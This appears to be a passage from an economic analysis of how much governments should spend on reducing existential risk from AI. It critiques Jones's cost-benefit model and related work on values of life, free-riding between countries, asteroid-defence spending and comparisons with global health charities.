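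The zeros come from cases where the first dollar buys too little safety. In Jones's approximation, spending nothing is best if the product of three numbers is below one: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (0.5 in the baseline), the number of years of spending (10), and the value of removing all of the removable risk, in years of GDP (0.6). Their product is 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the product would be 0.3 and spending nothing would be best.

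### A mismatch in the baseline

The factor of 10 in that product looks like a mistake. Ten years of spending buys ten times as much safety as one year but also costs ten times as much, and the model seems to count only one year's cost.

In the baseline result, removing all of the removable risk is worth 60 per cent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk, so the programme would cost almost four times what it is worth (own calculation). Jones's introduction correctly spreads a willingness to pay of about one year's GDP over 20 years, which gives 5 per cent a year before any allowance for imperfect effectiveness.

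Charging for all ten years lowers the baseline result from 15.8 per cent to zero. A life would have to be worth about $24 million to justify any spending, which is above even HHS's high estimate of $21.5 million. On the same basis, a risk of 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent gives Jones's 15.8 per cent, and a risk of 5 per cent gives 8.3 per cent (own calculations). Such risks are plausible. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

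The rough rule needs the same correction, because its 1.8 per cent is the total cost as a share of one year's GDP, or about $520 billion. Spread over ten years, that is 0.18 per cent of GDP a year (own calculations).

The result that the US should spend nothing on a 1 per cent risk depends on the assumption that it takes a year's GDP, about $29 trillion, to remove half of the removable risk. Jones has no evidence for that number, so the result does not show that spending nothing is right. If $1 trillion over ten years would achieve as much, the best spending on a 1 per cent risk would be about 1.2 per cent of GDP a year (own calculation). That agrees with the conclusion in the published abstract of Jones's paper, that at least 1 per cent a year is justified in most cases, but it requires safety research to be about 29 times cheaper than in the baseline.

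A simpler test doesn't use the model. At $10 million per life, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion to 340 million Americans. In his slides, Jones calls spending of $100 billion, about a third of 1 per cent of GDP, straightforward to justify. That spending would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1 to 0.997 per cent (own calculations). Whether it would cut the risk that much is a question about AI safety research, not economics.

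### US and income-scaled values

Switching to income-scaled values with an elasticity of 1 leaves R at 180, so the rough rule still gives 1.8 per cent of GDP. In dollars, the amount falls from about $1,530 per person in the US to $255 for someone with a sixth of US income (own calculations).

The share also depends on the elasticity. For the same person, an elasticity of 0.5 raises R to 441 and the share to about 4.2 per cent, while an elasticity of 1.5 lowers R to 73 and the share to 0.7 per cent (own calculations).

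The mismatch between US values of life and world consumption, which distorted the risk cutoffs, also distorts estimates of how much to spend. The next table shows the effect on the rough rule and on the full model corrected to charge for all ten years. The full model uses a risk of 10 per cent, and a given share of GDP buys the same cut in risk in every row (own calculations).

| Value of life | Consumption | R | Rough rule, 1% risk | Full model, 10% risk |
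|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | US | 180 | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| World average | World average | 180 | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| US | World average | 1,080 | 9.7% | 34.5% |
| World average | US | 30 | 0.3% | 0% |

(The rough-rule column is the total bill as a share of one year's GDP, and the last column is a share of every year's GDP for ten years.)

In the third row, the rough estimate rises more than fivefold, but the full estimate only about doubles. This is because extra spending in the full model has diminishing returns, and each further dollar comes out of a smaller income. In the last row, a planner spends nothing to reduce a 10 per cent risk of extinction because of the opposite mismatch.

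Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, avoid dollar values by asking what share of consumption people would give up. Their planner has log utility, discounts the future at 3 per cent and expects safe AI to bring growth of 30 per cent a year. The planner would permanently give up 87.5 per cent of all consumption to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. It would still give up at least 10 per cent if the risk were 1 per cent immediately and another 1 per cent after 50 years.

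These figures are so high partly because the payment removes the risk completely, whereas Jones's spending removes only some of it. Fast growth also raises them, because when consumption grows by 30 per cent a year, giving up seven eighths of it sets people back by only about seven years (own calculation).

The utility function still includes a value of life. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value, as if that level were a dollar a year. With log utility, a year of life is worth 10.8 times a year's consumption. Using Jones's ratio of 6 instead would lower the 87.5 per cent to 80 per cent, and Clancy's ratio of 2 would lower it to 70 per cent (own calculations). The choice has a modest effect because the planner mainly wants to protect future growth.

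The choice has a much larger effect when curvature is above 1. Growiec and Prettner prefer a curvature of 1.5, at which their planner refuses AI if the immediate risk exceeds 0.28 per cent. With their starting point, that curvature makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption (own calculation). No evidence on the VSL supports a value that high. Their claim that a planner with curvature above 1 would pay almost everything to avoid extinction deserves less weight for the same reason.

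### Whose lives count?

A government has to decide which people to count as well as what each life is worth. Shulman and Thornley begin with a US government that counts only Americans. They propose measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. These measures would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, of which up to $10 billion might go to AI safety and governance. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they expect the measures to cut the risk of one by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation.

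With $7 million per life, the low end of DOT's range, and heavy discounting, this gives the $646 billion benefit mentioned earlier. About 80 per cent of it goes to Americans already alive, so the measures pass a cost-benefit test even if the government gives no weight to foreigners or future generations. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, including a risk cut of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. But the size of the risk cut is their own judgement, and the benefits are proportional to it.

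They also consider a measure that would cut the risk by the same 0.1 points but cost $1 trillion. On the cautious figures, the US would not buy it alone. The table extends their calculation to the rest of the world. The first row is theirs, and the others are this report's calculations, with an elasticity of 1.

| Lives counted | Average value of a life | Expected lives saved | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
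| Americans | $7 million | 181,500 | $0.65 trillion |
| Everyone, income-scaled | $1.2 million | 5 million | $3.0 trillion |
| Everyone, US value for all | $7 million | 5 million | $17.8 trillion |

Counting everyone multiplies the number of lives by about 28. Scaling the values by income cancels most of that increase, but the benefit is still more than four times what it is when only Americans count. A US government that counted foreigners at all would therefore buy the $1 trillion measure, whichever value it used. The choice of value would matter for a measure that cost, say, $10 trillion.

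Shulman and Thornley point out that the Biden administration already counted harm to foreigners in its estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide. If the US pays and equity weights use American income as the reference, American dollars have a weight of 1, so the benefit is the same as in the last row when ε and η are both 1.

A coalition of self-interested governments can reach the total in the second row. If every government counts only its own citizens and values them at what they would pay for their own safety, the benefits add up to the income-scaled total of $3.0 trillion. If the governments split a $1 trillion bill in proportion to their benefits, the US would pay about $218 billion for a benefit of $646 billion, and every other country would get the same return of about three to one (own calculations). The income-scaled value is therefore the natural one for a bargain between such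 governments. Using the US value for everyone requires at least one government to care about foreigners as much as its own citizens.

The corrected version of Jones's model shows how much cooperation could add. The table again starts from a risk of 10 per cent, half of which can be removed. The world economy is about four times the size of the US economy, since the average person worldwide has a sixth of the average US income (own calculations).

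| Who pays | Lives counted | Share of payers' GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Americans | 15.8% | 6.7% |
| US | Everyone, income-scaled | 30% | 5.6% |
| US | Everyone, US value for all | 48% | 5.2% |
| All countries | Everyone, income-scaled | 9.5% | 5.4% |

All countries together would spend more than twice as many dollars as the US would spend alone for Americans, and each person would sacrifice less. But each country would prefer the others to pay. If the US spent 15.8 per cent, any country whose economy was less than about 70 per cent the size of the US economy would do best to add nothing. Without the US, a country acting alone would spend only if its economy were at least 24 per cent the size of the US economy (own calculations). Small countries would spend nothing, even though their citizens value their lives as highly, relative to income, as Americans do.

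Economists call this free-riding. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, describes survival as a global public good, since one country's spending protects every country. Leigh adds that companies profit from more capable AI, while much of the benefit of better safeguards goes to rivals and future generations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem for governments, which may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own AI industry if they think other countries are not doing the same.

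### What asteroid defence suggests

Actual spending on asteroids, another extinction risk, gives some idea of how governments behave. Chevalier estimates that an asteroid has a 2.4-in-a-million chance each year of destroying the US or a substantial part of it. NASA has spent at most $3 billion on reducing this risk since 2015, and in 2022 it changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier guesses that this work has halved the risk. Over ten years, that saves about 4,100 American lives in expectation (own calculation), at a cost of roughly $0.75 million each. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, because the average American has 40 years left to live and will have 30 left after a decade.

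The gap depends on rough inputs. About two fifths of the risk comes from smaller asteroids that would destroy a city if they hit the US, but the calculation treats them as if they would kill all Americans. Leaving them out raises the cost per life to about $1.2 million. Counting everyone the larger asteroids could kill lowers it to about $51,000 (own calculations). A US government that cared equally about all lives would thus have an even larger gap to explain.

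Europe spends about half as much per person as the US, in line with its lower incomes and VSL estimates, so it falls short of its own benchmark by a similar proportion. Income scaling with an elasticity of 1 would predict this difference, although both spend only about a tenth of the expected level, and two cases are weak evidence. Other countries spend almost nothing.

If spending is low because people consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, Jones's benchmark is too high for AI as well. If it is low because they misjudge very small probabilities, the low spending is a mistake and the benchmark still applies. Public opinion fits the second explanation better. In a survey cited by Chevalier, only 9 per cent of Americans opposed asteroid defence by NASA, and 60 per cent thought it should be the agency's highest priority. Voters may find the risk from AI even harder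 to judge, because experts disagree about its probability. When Chevalier wrote in September 2025, Congress and the president had kept asteroid defence in the 2026 budget while cutting spending on AI risk.

Free-riding is a better explanation for why some countries spend nothing than for how much the US spends. The $0.75 million figure already excludes foreign lives, and the US had few other countries to rely on. To the extent that free-riding is the cause, the remedy is an agreement to share costs rather than a change to the value of life.

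A less worrying explanation is that the US paid $0.75 million per life but would have paid more if necessary. Someone who buys a smoke alarm for $20 may value the protection at $500. Chevalier's calculation gives the right value only if halving the risk a second time would have cost as little as the first, and she notes that the second may have cost more. If the next step in asteroid defence is far more expensive, stopping at $3 billion may be consistent with a VSL of $7.5 million.

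Chevalier expects cooperation on AI to be harder than on asteroids because AI, unlike asteroids, makes money. If the US slows its own AI development, countries that care more about the immediate economic benefits might speed up theirs and undo some of the reduction in risk. In that case, American spending would reduce the risk less than Jones assumes, whatever value of life is used.

### Cheaper ways to save lives

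A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) objects that $10 million per life is a poor guide to spending. The best global health charities save a life in a poor country for about $5,000, which is 1/2,000 as much, and with much more certainty.

The $10 million is the most that Americans would pay to prevent one expected death among themselves, while the $5,000 is the price of preventing a death elsewhere. A programme that saves lives for $5,000 each easily passes a cost-benefit test at any of the values considered here. Even at the income-scaled value of $107,000 for low-income countries, its benefits are about 21 times its costs (own calculation). AI safety spending could pass the same test and still be a worse use of money than malaria nets, but the existence of malaria nets does not make it a waste. Comparing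 the two requires a cost per life saved for each.

The table shows how much $100 billion would have to reduce the risk of extinction to meet each standard (own calculations, without discounting).

| Standard | Required cut in risk |
|---|---|
| Americans only, $10 million per life | 0.003 points |
| Everyone, income-scaled ($1.7 million on average) | 0.0007 points |
| Everyone, US value for all | 0.0001 points |
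| Everyone, as cheap as the best health charities | 0.24 points |

The last standard is about 80 times as demanding as the first. Spending $100 billion would have to remove almost a quarter of the risk if the risk is 1 per cent, but only one fortieth if it is 10 per cent.

A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible should use the last row. The donor doesn't need a value of life, because the budget is fixed and only the number of lives saved per dollar matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, similarly avoids using a value of life by minimising the probability of catastrophe within a fixed limit on lost AI services. But someone still has to set the budget, and that requires a value of life. A government deciding whether to tax its citizens for their own safety should use the first row. Few governments treat foreign health programmes as the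 alternative use of such money, and those programmes would become more expensive per life saved long before they had absorbed $100 billion a year.

Counting years of life instead of deaths would favour the health charities, because many of the people they save are young children. Giving weight to future generations would favour preventing extinction.

Present spending is far below any of these sums. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year, but that figure is now out of date. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview, which advises philanthropists, directed over $60 million in 2025, and the total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026 (own calculation). Even $1 billion a year would be only about 0.003 per cent of US GDP. For Americans alone, it would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.00003 percentage points,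 and it would match the best health charities if it cut the risk by 0.0024 points (own calculations).

Another commenter on the same post asks how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and what Jones assumed about it. The US and income-scaled standards for the whole world differ by a factor of six, while Jones's baseline and the cheaper research considered above differ by a factor of 29. No study has settled which of the latter two is closer to the truth.
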